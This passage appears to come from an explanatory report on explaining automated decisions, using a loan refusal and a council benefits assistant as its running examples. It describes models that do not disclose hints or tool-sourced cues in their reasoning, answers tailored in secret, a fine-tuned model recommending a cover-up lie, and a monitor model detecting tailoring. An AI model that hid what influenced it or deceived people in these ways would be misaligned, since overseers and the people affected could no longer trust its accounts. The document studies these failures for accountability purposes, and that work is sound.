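Real models offer far more explanations to choose from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) studies German Credit, a standard research dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty inputs each. With a common type of opaque model, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that someone giving an explanation could choose one that discourages people from contesting a decision. The simplest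 protection is to let the applicant choose the change. If she asks what her score would have been without one particular debt, the bank doesn't get to choose the distance measure.

A counterfactual explanation is also true only of the model the bank ran. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit data with one model, then tried them on a second model that had reached the same decision about that person. Fewer than half worked on the second model. An applicant who spends a year halving her debts could therefore be refused again if the bank has since replaced its model, unless the bank promised to honour what it told her.

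### Writing the reasons in a refusal letter

The law often requires a lender to give specific reasons, so somebody has to put the shares into words. The analyst should first group inputs that measure the same thing. Suppose the bank's model split the debt deduction equally between the debt ratio and the total amount owed, which rose and fell together. Measured against the average applicant, each input's share would be −15, and both would rank below income and credit history, at −20 each. Because the developers had measured debt twice, the letter would list it below the other two reasons even though its combined share, −30, was the largest.

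After that she can list the negative shares from largest to smallest, with the applicant's own figures next to the comparison figures, and add at least one counterfactual that the applicant can act on. For the loan applicant, the result might be:

> We refused your application because you scored 560 and we require at least 620. The average applicant scores 630, and you scored lower for three reasons. Debt repayments take up 40% of your income, compared with 30% for the average applicant, which lowered your score by 30 points. Your income is £30,000, compared with £40,000, which lowered it by 20 points. Your credit history covers four years, compared with eight, which lowered it by another 20 points. If repayments took up 20% of your income, you would have scored 620. The debts we counted include one of £6,200. If it is not yours, please tell us, because without it you would have scored 635.

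This is much more useful than "excessive obligations in relation to income", and it reveals little about the model that a competitor could use. It also contains several statements that somebody can check.

### Does changing the input change the score?

An ombudsman who can run the model should first change the debt ratio from 40% to 20%, keep the other inputs the same, and check whether the score rises to 620. She can test the share of the score attributed to each input in the same way. If the debt ratio's share is correct, lowering the ratio to the average of 30% should add 30 points.

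The bank's model passes both tests because it is a weighted sum. More complex models often fail the second test. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values can be useless for predicting what a change to an input will do. The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the score and the average comparison score. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, each one gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

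An applicant can't tell from income's share of her score whether a small pay rise would help her. Suppose a model's only input is income, and the applicant, who earns £30,000, scores 560, while people who earn £40,000 score 630. Income's share is −70 because it accounts for the whole difference. In one such model, a rise to £32,000 would increase her score to 574. In another, the same rise would lower it to 550, and the score would start to climb only above £35,000. The share is −70 in both models because it depends only on the scores at £30,000 and £40,000.

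Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any input and any person, provided the type of model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the shares to decide between two claims, for example that raising an input raises the score or that it lowers it. Specificity is the test's lowest probability, across all the models for which the first claim is true, of accepting it. Sensitivity is the corresponding figure for the second. For any such test:

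specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit, so no way of reading the shares is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

To test whether the worst-case proof matters for real models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases per network, they moved individual inputs up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and recorded which direction raised the output. They then tried to predict that direction from the shares each explanation method assigned to the inputs. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better, but not reliably.

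The experiment is a little unfair to SHAP, because it assumes that a larger positive share means raising the input would help. That assumption is wrong even in the bank's model, where the applicant's income has a share of −20 because it is below average, yet raising it would help her. An analyst who knows the comparison figures could divide −20 by the income gap of −10 and recover the correct weight of 2. But this works only for weighted sums, and the proof shows that no way of interpreting the shares works for flexible models in general.

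Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model many times with altered inputs. The cost depends heavily on how specific the question is. They consider models whose output can't change faster than the input does, and ask whether a 5% change in the inputs ever moves the output by more than 1%. For ten inputs altered together, finding such an effect with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 runs. By their formula for a single input, five runs are enough:

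1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)^5 ≈ 0.92

A question about one named debt takes only a single run, because the applicant has already specified the change.

### Do the reasons survive small changes?

The ombudsman can next change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the main reason stays the same. She might alter the income by £100 or draw a new sample of comparison applicants. In the letter above, debt counts for ten points more than income. If a new sample had an average income of £46,000, income's share would be −32 and the order would reverse. The letter should then say that debt and income both counted heavily, without ranking them.

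A stricter version of this check is to retrain the model on scrambled outcomes, so that it has nothing real to learn, and compare the explanations. Using a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy hard to distinguish from those of the same type of model trained on random labels. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, describe a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected a prediction: many methods produced similar maps for trained and untrained networks. Researchers took a while to notice, partly because the maps highlighted what people expected to see.

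### Do different methods agree?

Many analysts run several explanation methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal with two explanations, one showing that a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and the other that it counted against it.

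The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for instance, is the proportion of the top inputs that two explanations share, and rank agreement is the proportion that also have the same position in both. Comparing the applicant with average applicants and with approved applicants gives shares to the same three inputs, so feature agreement is 1. But debt and income swap places and only credit history keeps its position (counting it as third where it ties with income), so rank agreement is 1/3.

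They then compared six methods on four datasets, including German Credit and data on 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had rated for risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has twenty inputs and the COMPAS data has seven. It was stronger still for news articles, where each word is an input. Most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.

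LIME and a version of SHAP did agree closely on photographs divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose for reasons unrelated to the explanation's accuracy. About a third of the reasons were that one method was newer or had better theory behind it, and about another third were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition.

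Choosing an explanation by intuition is especially risky when checking for discrimination. If a model relies on an applicant's sex, the correct explanation may well be the surprising one, and an analyst who prefers the more plausible one will reject it.

One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to train models so that the methods agree more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This could spare developers some confusion, but when a model has been trained to make the methods agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that the explanation is right.

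Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For example, SHAP gives a different main reason for the applicant's score with each of the two comparison groups. When methods disagree, the ombudsman should work out what each one measures, then test the claim that matters by running the model.

### When the bank has a reason to mislead

So far we have assumed that the bank wants to give a good explanation. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, as when developers look for faults in their own model. The context of a refused loan is usually adversarial, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank.

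Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could badly mislead people about how its model makes decisions. For three datasets, they built models that decided purely on race or, for German Credit, purely on sex. They then disguised each model so that its LIME or SHAP explanations would look harmless. Both methods test a model on artificial variations of real cases, and the disguised models behaved differently on those than on real cases.

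| Dataset | LIME: harmless input came first | SHAP: harmless input came first | Original decisions kept (LIME disguise) | Original decisions kept (SHAP disguise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

In the German Credit test, the model refused people because of their sex, but LIME usually gave the main reason as the size of their loan repayments relative to their income, a reason that a regulator would consider normal.

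SHAP was harder to fool, and disguising a model from it changed between 9% and 25% of the decisions. The disguises that worked on LIME failed against SHAP, so running both methods can catch some cheating. *SHLIME* (2025) works on a defence, using Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as its reference. More simply, an ombudsman can take real applicants' files, change only the recorded sex, and compare the decisions. A model that decides by sex can pass this test only by changing its decisions about people with similar files.

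Deliberately disguising a model would be fraud, and there is no evidence here that any lender has done it. Bordt and colleagues make the more worrying argument that a company doesn't need to cheat, because it can try several respectable methods and settings and report whichever result suits it. They used four methods to explain one person's prediction from an income model with 12 inputs. SHAP gave the first input a large share, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, ranked the ninth highest. In a small artificial example, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another.

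The company can also choose between models. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but even when they agreed on a patient, SHAP could give a different explanation for each model. An outsider would find it hard to argue that the company should have used the other model.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its output. They add that explanations become useless once an outside examiner can run the model, because she can test it directly for problems such as discrimination.

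There may be no uniquely correct reason for the refusal, but the bank could still give a false one. "Without this debt you would have scored 635" is either true or false, and so is "your income lowered your score by 20 points compared with the average applicant". The bank can choose which question to answer, but it has much less choice about the answer once the question is fixed.

The second conclusion is right about discrimination, but it goes too far for individual refusals. A real model may have hundreds of inputs, and an explanation helps the examiner decide where to begin. The explanation also commits the bank to a claim that can be shown to be false. In the Austrian phone contract case, the company's false statement that it had given certain data "equal weighting" helped the court see that something was wrong.

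### Fixed baselines, audits and readable models

The bank is less able to pick a convenient reason if it has to fix the comparison group, the method and its settings before it considers any applications. If it included these choices in the fingerprint it publishes for the model and cut-off, an expert could later confirm that it had explained every refusal in the same way. Bordt and colleagues would object that nobody can show one comparison group to be the correct one, but that seems less serious when the rule is fixed. Accounting rules are also partly arbitrary, but they stop a company from changing its method each year to make its profits look better. The bank could still choose a rule that favours it overall, so it would be better for a regulator to set the rule. Fixing the comparison group also doesn't avoid Bilodeau and colleagues' result, which holds whichever group the bank uses.

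An auditor with the source code and training data can also audit the explanation software and rule out crude manipulation and unreasonable settings. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but point out that many reasonable settings would remain and that the audit could take a lot of time and staff. An auditor with limited time should probably spend most of it testing decisions, and check the explanation software by comparing a sample of refusal letters with new runs of the model.

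The bank could instead use a model simple enough for people to read. Kim and Doshi-Velez note that the model is then its own explanation, which reduces the risk of conflicting explanations. Some risk remains, since the three-input formula at the start of this example supports three different main reasons. But an applicant who has the formula can work out all three, and any counterfactual she likes, so she no longer depends on the ones the bank selects.

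Kim and Doshi-Velez mention several drawbacks of readable models: they are much worse at recognising images, a company may be tied to its existing systems, and sharing the model may expose trade secrets. For credit data, the loss of accuracy may be small. Krishna and colleagues trained four models on the German Credit dataset and tested them on 200 applicants. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, was right 74% of the time. A neural network was right 70% of the time, and the most accurate of the four, a random forest of 50 decision trees, was right 75% of the time. German Credit is a small and widely used dataset, and a lender with millions of records might gain more from a complex model.

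A monotone model can be too complicated to read, but its design guarantees that raising a chosen input never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. Kim and Doshi-Velez give the example of income in credit scoring. The applicant could then be sure that a pay rise alone wouldn't lower her score, which she couldn't have learned from a Shapley value. She would still have to ask the bank how many points the rise would add.

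## Asking a language model why it gave an answer

Unlike the bank's scoring model, a language model will offer reasons for its output when somebody asks, but those reasons need checking.

Suppose a council runs an assistant that advises people on benefits. A man with £7,000 in savings and an income of £1,450 a month asks whether he should apply for a housing grant. The grant is open to anyone with less than £10,000 in savings and an income below £1,600 a month, so he qualifies. (The grant and all the figures are invented.) The assistant looks up his council file and advises him not to apply. An investigator wants to know why the assistant gave that advice.

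She can ask the model, which might reply that his savings are too high. The reply may be a good guide to how the model treats people like him, but she would have to test it to find out.

She can read the chain of thought, which is the text the model wrote before its answer, if the council kept it. Because each new token depends on the text so far, anything the model wrote earlier could have affected the answer. The chain of thought might mention something the answer left out, such as an old note in the man's file. The chain of thought may also be incomplete, because much of the computation never becomes text.

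A questioner can also examine the model's internal activity if whoever holds its weights co-operates. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these to see which concepts they represent, and alter them to see whether the answer changes.

### A new session reads a transcript

If the investigator opens a new session a month later, pastes in the assistant's advice and asks why it gave that advice, the model will have no memory of the first conversation. It can use only the pasted text and what it learned in training, so its reply is a guess that another company's model could also make.

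If someone asks the question in the original session, however, the reply can draw on some of the activations that led to the answer. This is possible because the software keeps intermediate results for the earlier text and uses them to compute later tokens, as a background document in *Latent Introspection* (2026) explains.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the accounts that Anthropic's Claude models give of their intentions depend on their earlier activations. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply. In the next turn, the model normally described the word as an accident. When he also planted activations representing "bread" before the word, the model described it as intentional. Its account therefore depended on earlier activations as well as on the visible text. Calling the word intentional was also wrong,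 since Lindsey had chosen it.

An investigator can closely recreate the original situation by giving the same version of the model everything it originally received, including the system instructions and any files, and adding her question at the end. The model then recomputes nearly the same activations, which it would not do if she pasted in only the answer or used a newer version.

### The hint experiment

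To find out whether a chain of thought leaves out something important, researchers add a cue whose effect they can measure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue pointing to a different answer, such as a line saying that an expert favours C.
3. Check whether the answer has changed to C.
4. If it has, check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

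Suppose researchers do this with 100 questions. The answer switches to C on 40 of them, and the chain of thought mentions the expert in 10 of those 40. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. In the other 30 cases, the expert's opinion apparently changed the answer, but someone reading the reasoning wouldn't know. The rate excludes the 60 answers that didn't switch because the expert's opinion probably didn't influence them.

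A few answers might have switched by chance. If four in 100 change to C when researchers repeat the question without the expert cue, then about 36 of the 40 switches are due to the cue.

A 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues made the experiment well known. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was the first option, and models then favoured the first option on new questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the models' reasoning never mentioned such cues.

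Those models predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the same study's result as less than 20%.) The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

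Young then ran the experiment on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

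The disclosure rate also depended on the type of hint. When the hint was somebody's opinion, the models disclosed it 53.9% of the time on average. They disclosed hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An investigator therefore can't assume that a model's average disclosure rate applies to the influence she suspects.

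The most useful result for her is probably the comparison between the chain of thought and the answer that users see. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but it may be missing simply because answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, the man who asked about the grant is much less likely to find an influence acknowledged in the advice he received than in the reasoning, which the council may not show him.

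These percentages depend on how one judges whether a passage counts as disclosure. Young applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

### When the influence comes from a file

In most of these experiments the hint is in the user's message, but the benefits assistant also reads a file that the man may never have seen. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where the hint appears.

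The researchers asked 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, for their views on issues such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave each model evidence of the user's own leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. The evidence was either a plain summary of what the user thought or raw material from which the model had to infer the user's views.

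To count as disclosure under their test, the chain of thought has to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Listing the man's old note among the contents of his file wouldn't be enough.

All 15 models disclosed less when the evidence came from a tool than when the user supplied it, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it.

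A low disclosure rate matters less if a model rarely follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often hidden tailoring happens overall:

hidden tailoring = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

For the 100 questions above, this is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. In the study, hidden tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results on every model.

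One possible remedy is to instruct the model to name its sources and state how each one shaped the answer. This instruction narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less of what they took from the user's message, so the instruction made them less open overall.

Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how much each answer had been tailored. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would score the tailored one higher about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the answer raised that rate by at most two percentage points, with no detectable benefit when the evidence came from a tool.

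All these models have public weights, and the results may not carry over to the leading closed models. OpenAI reports that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor.

### Whether the answer needed the reasoning

A chain of thought can mention every influence on an answer and still have no effect on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes go on writing long after the answer is settled, and findings that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. For example, a model that can't do a long calculation in one step has to use the intermediate results it writes down, but it may not need any written reasoning to advise someone on whether to apply for a grant.

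An investigator who can edit the chain of thought can test this. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then let Claude models finish. These edits changed the answers much more on some tasks than on others. In the grant case, she could change "savings of £7,000" to "savings of £17,000" in the reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the advice stayed the same, the passage about savings probably didn't lead to it.

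### Training and instructions change the reasons

The organisation that trains or configures a model can also change the kind of reason the model gives. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three fairly small models: LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B.

They fine-tuned two new versions of each model, training it a little further on chosen examples. One version learned from rules about fairness and cheating from an existing dataset of social norms. The other learned from rewritten rules that broke those norms, often for selfish reasons. The researchers then gave all the versions 100 dilemmas in which the model had to choose whether to reveal or conceal something and explain why. They ran each version with no special instructions, with instructions to uphold norms such as honesty, and with instructions to break them.

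In one dilemma, an employee called Dave is using company computers to mine cryptocurrency. The original LLaMA model's answer was to reveal this because "honesty is the best policy". The answer from the version trained on norm-breaking rules was to claim that he was running a simulation, because this would protect his privacy and reputation.

Two researchers classified a sample of the explanations without knowing which version had written them. With no special instructions, 40% of the original LLaMA model's explanations appealed to rules or policy and 40% to moral principles. After the norm-breaking training, 85% appealed to self-interest. Instructions alone could also produce this change or reverse it. The original model reached the same 85% when told to break norms, and even the norm-breaking version appealed to moral principles every time when told to uphold them.

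The other models changed less, or less clearly. After the norm-breaking training, about 65% of Pixtral's explanations appealed to self-interest, but many of its outputs were incoherent. About 70% of Qwen's explanations still appealed to moral principles.

The researchers classified 180 explanations per model, spread equally over nine combinations of version and instructions, so each percentage rests on only 20 explanations. All the dilemmas were variations on two scenarios. GPT-5 mini had also written the norm-breaking training material, including its selfish reasons, and the models may partly have copied the style of that material. But the changes in LLaMA are too large to be chance, and if a model copies its style of justification from training material, that is itself a reason to distrust its explanations.

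In a separate test on 1,819 situations, another language model judged whether LLaMA's responses matched the reference norm and whether the stated rule fitted the proposed action. For the norm-breaking version, 63.4% of responses did not match the norm but gave a rule that fitted the action, compared with 8.3% for the original. A clear explanation that fits the action is therefore weak evidence that the action was right.

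Nguyen and colleagues recognise that the explanations may not match the computation behind them, but propose treating them as testimony because, in Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum judges the account an actor gives. This seems wrong as a way to explain a single decision, since the council could change the reasons it offers by editing the assistant's instructions. The explanations are better evidence about the council and its supplier. If the assistant's explanations kept citing the need to save public money, the investigator should ask who had written that into its instructions or training data.

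### Do models know anything special about themselves?

A model's explanation is more useful if it contains information an outsider couldn't have worked out from the same text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that models' explanations do contain such information.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted how it would answer for a slightly different patient, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

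gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain would be 0.04/0.20, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable, and only the second question showed that the model didn't apply it.

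The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines reject having a language model explain itself. These results support that position when the explanation is the final answer given to an affected person. They also suggest that an investigator would be foolish to ignore such an explanation, because it often points to what she should test. However, the models wrote their explanations along with their answers, so the results provide little evidence about explanations requested in a new session a month later.

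Other evidence is mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. In one study it describes, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and the results suggested that the model had information an observer lacked. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have special access to how they would behave, but that this access doesn't readily carry over from one task to another.

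Lindsey tested self-knowledge more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. To make a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before using the word, and also identify the thought.

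Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. It may have made up the other details of its reports, such as a thought seeming "overly intense". When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

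Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the model was detecting the injection itself, since it may only have detected that something was odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged and used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had roughly matched Claude's pattern in the original test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", they couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude model, and they don't conclude that language models are incapable of introspection.

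Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that models could detect an injection without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is more favourable. It traces a path inside a model from the injected pattern to the report, which shows that the report depends on internal states, though it calls the experiment highly artificial. Even reliable detection of this kind would be of limited use to an investigator who wants to know which ordinary part of the man's file led to the advice, because ordinary influences don't stand out as intrusions.

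### Reading the activations

Researchers can also bypass the model's reports and read its activations. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way of doing this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model is disposed to use at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to use them. It relies on a table of numbers calculated once for each layer:

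J = average of [ change in the final layer's activations / small change in this layer's activations ]

The average covers many positions in a thousand texts and includes effects on much later words. To get a reading, the researchers multiply the layer's current activations by J, convert the result into a score for each word, as the model does at its last step, and take the highest-scoring words.

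In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly in the lens readings just before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The lens can also find steps that the model doesn't write down. While the model copied out a sentence about a painting and silently worked out 3² − 2, the readings included "nine" and then "seven".

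The activations that a model can report are a small part of the whole. The researchers split the pattern for each concept into the part that the lens can read, which made up about 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. A model can therefore represent something in a form that it can hardly report.

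What the model can report also depends on the question. When the researchers asked for the next word in a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readings. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading the same passage. It had used the grammatical rule both times. A leading question may therefore put a concept into the model's activations that wasn't there in that form when it gave the original answer.

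In the grant example, someone with access to the weights could replay the recorded case and check which words appeared as the model read the man's file. If "stress" appeared at an old note about a difficult application, they could remove that pattern and see whether the advice changed. This would be much stronger evidence than the model's own explanation because it would test a possible cause of the advice.

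The lens has serious limits, though. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss "withdrawn application". Anthropic notes that the readable part isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts. A reading with no suspicious words therefore doesn't rule out a problem. And for a closed model, only the provider can take the reading, so the investigator would depend on a company with an interest in the result.

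### Investigating one answer

None of these sources is reliable enough to establish why the assistant advised the man not to apply, but the investigator can use the first two to find possible reasons to test.

1. **Preserve the record.** She gets the council to save the full decision record, including the chain of thought, before anyone asks the model anything. The file contains a note that the man withdrew an application in 2024 because he found the form stressful. The chain of thought lists the note but never returns to it.

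2. **Ask open questions.** In a copy of the session, she asks what led to the advice. She doesn't ask whether it was because of his savings, since that might work like the hints in the experiments.

3. **Repeat them.** She asks in 20 separate copies, so that no reply affects the next. The model gives his savings as the main reason 13 times, his income five times and the withdrawn application twice. This shows which explanation it gives most often. It doesn't show which is true.

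4. **Turn each reason into a prediction.** If his savings led to the advice, the model should usually advise him to apply once they are much lower. The same goes for his income. If the note led to it, replacing the note should have that effect.

5. **Change the input.** She runs the original case and each altered case 50 times on the same version. She replaces the note with a harmless one of similar length, because deleting it would also make the file shorter. She also lowers his savings and income together, in case the model reacts only to the combination.

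| Case | Runs advising him not to apply |
|---|---|
| Original | 46 of 50 |
| Savings cut from £7,000 to £2,000 | 45 of 50 |
| Income cut from £1,450 to £1,000 | 47 of 50 |
| Savings and income both cut | 44 of 50 |
| Note replaced with "Changed his phone number in 2024" | 4 of 50 |

The model's most common explanation fails, but the one it gave only twice passes. If she had asked only once and accepted the answer, she would most likely have told the man that his savings were the problem.

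6. **Report the reason as a hypothesis.** She could write:

> In 46 of 50 runs with the recorded inputs and the same model version, the assistant advised the claimant not to apply. Its most common explanation was his savings, but lowering them made almost no difference to the advice. Replacing a note about an application he withdrew in 2024 reduced the number of runs with that advice to 4 of 50, so the note probably led to it. The model may have treated the note as a sign that he would rather not apply, but we haven't tested this.

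The man's advice can be corrected without the last two sentences, because he met the rules all along. The council still needs to follow them up, since other people's files may contain similar notes.

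## Giving human reviewers the means to answer for a decision

The benefits investigator could run the assistant dozens of times before reporting why it had advised the man not to apply, but the loan officer opened the applicant's file at 15:20 and confirmed her refusal at 15:21. If an ombudsman asked him why, he could say little more than that she had scored 560.

To answer for the refusal, he would have needed evidence besides the score, enough understanding of the model to judge it, and authority to depart from the score. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) lists similar requirements for accountability: understanding suited to the person's responsibility, access to evidence, decision authority and a chance to respond. An employee with a queue of files and a manager also needs time, and protection if they depart from the score.

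The bank's own records often show which of these is missing:

| The reviewer needs | In the loan case | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The application form, the credit file and a way to contact the applicant | Reviewers never open the form or contact anyone |
| Understanding | Which inputs lowered the score, and what mistakes the model tends to make | Identical reasons in file after file |
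| Time | Long enough to compare the listed debts with the form | Seconds per case, however complicated the file |
| Authority | Power to lend to someone who scored 560 | An override rate near zero |
| Protection | No penalty for a reasoned override that turns out badly | Overrides stop after a manager criticises one |

These signs can have innocent causes. For example, reviewers should rarely override a model that is nearly always right. The bank could check by giving experienced staff a random sample of refusals, with the scores hidden, and asking them to decide each case. If they would have lent in 10% of the cases while the usual reviewers override 0.2%, the usual reviewers are probably missing errors. The experienced staff might instead be more lenient, but reading some of the disputed files should show which explanation is right.

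### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who has only the model's inputs can do little more than repeat its work. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), in its draft guidance *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), therefore asks organisations whether their reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and whether they can correct or disregard its data. In one of the guidance's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but a reviewer might quickly notice that he had a dentist's appointment. An algorithm might also draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that a person left empty because the authorities protect her address.

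Something like this may have happened to the loan applicant, whose blank "years at address" box reached the model as a zero. An officer who saw only the model's inputs would think she had just moved, but one who had the form could ask her about the blank.

More information doesn't always help a reviewer. The AP points out that reviewers have their own biases, and that people may resent being asked for more details. The bank should let the officer ask about a debt or a box left blank, but he doesn't need to look through the applicant's social media.

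He doesn't need to follow the model's mathematics either. For this file, he needs to know that the debts lowered her score the most and that one debt of £6,200 decided the outcome. The bank can test this by asking him to predict whether she would have got the loan without that debt. Asking whether he found the explanation clear would be a poor test because, as Zhu and colleagues note, people can find an explanation clear without understanding the subject.

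### Two minutes a case

Suppose the officer has to review 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives him two minutes for each. In that time he can read the score and the main reasons, but he can't find out whose debt it is.

If a proper review takes twelve minutes, the same 240 cases need 48 hours of work, which would take six reviewers a day if they worked eight hours each without breaks or meetings. If each reviewer has six hours a day for files, the bank needs eight reviewers.

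A bank that won't pay for eight reviewers could have people review fewer cases. One officer working eight hours can review 40 cases a day at twelve minutes each, but somebody has to choose which 40. The obvious choice is applicants just below the cut-off, but this would exclude the loan applicant. She was 60 points short, though she would have scored 635 without the false debt.

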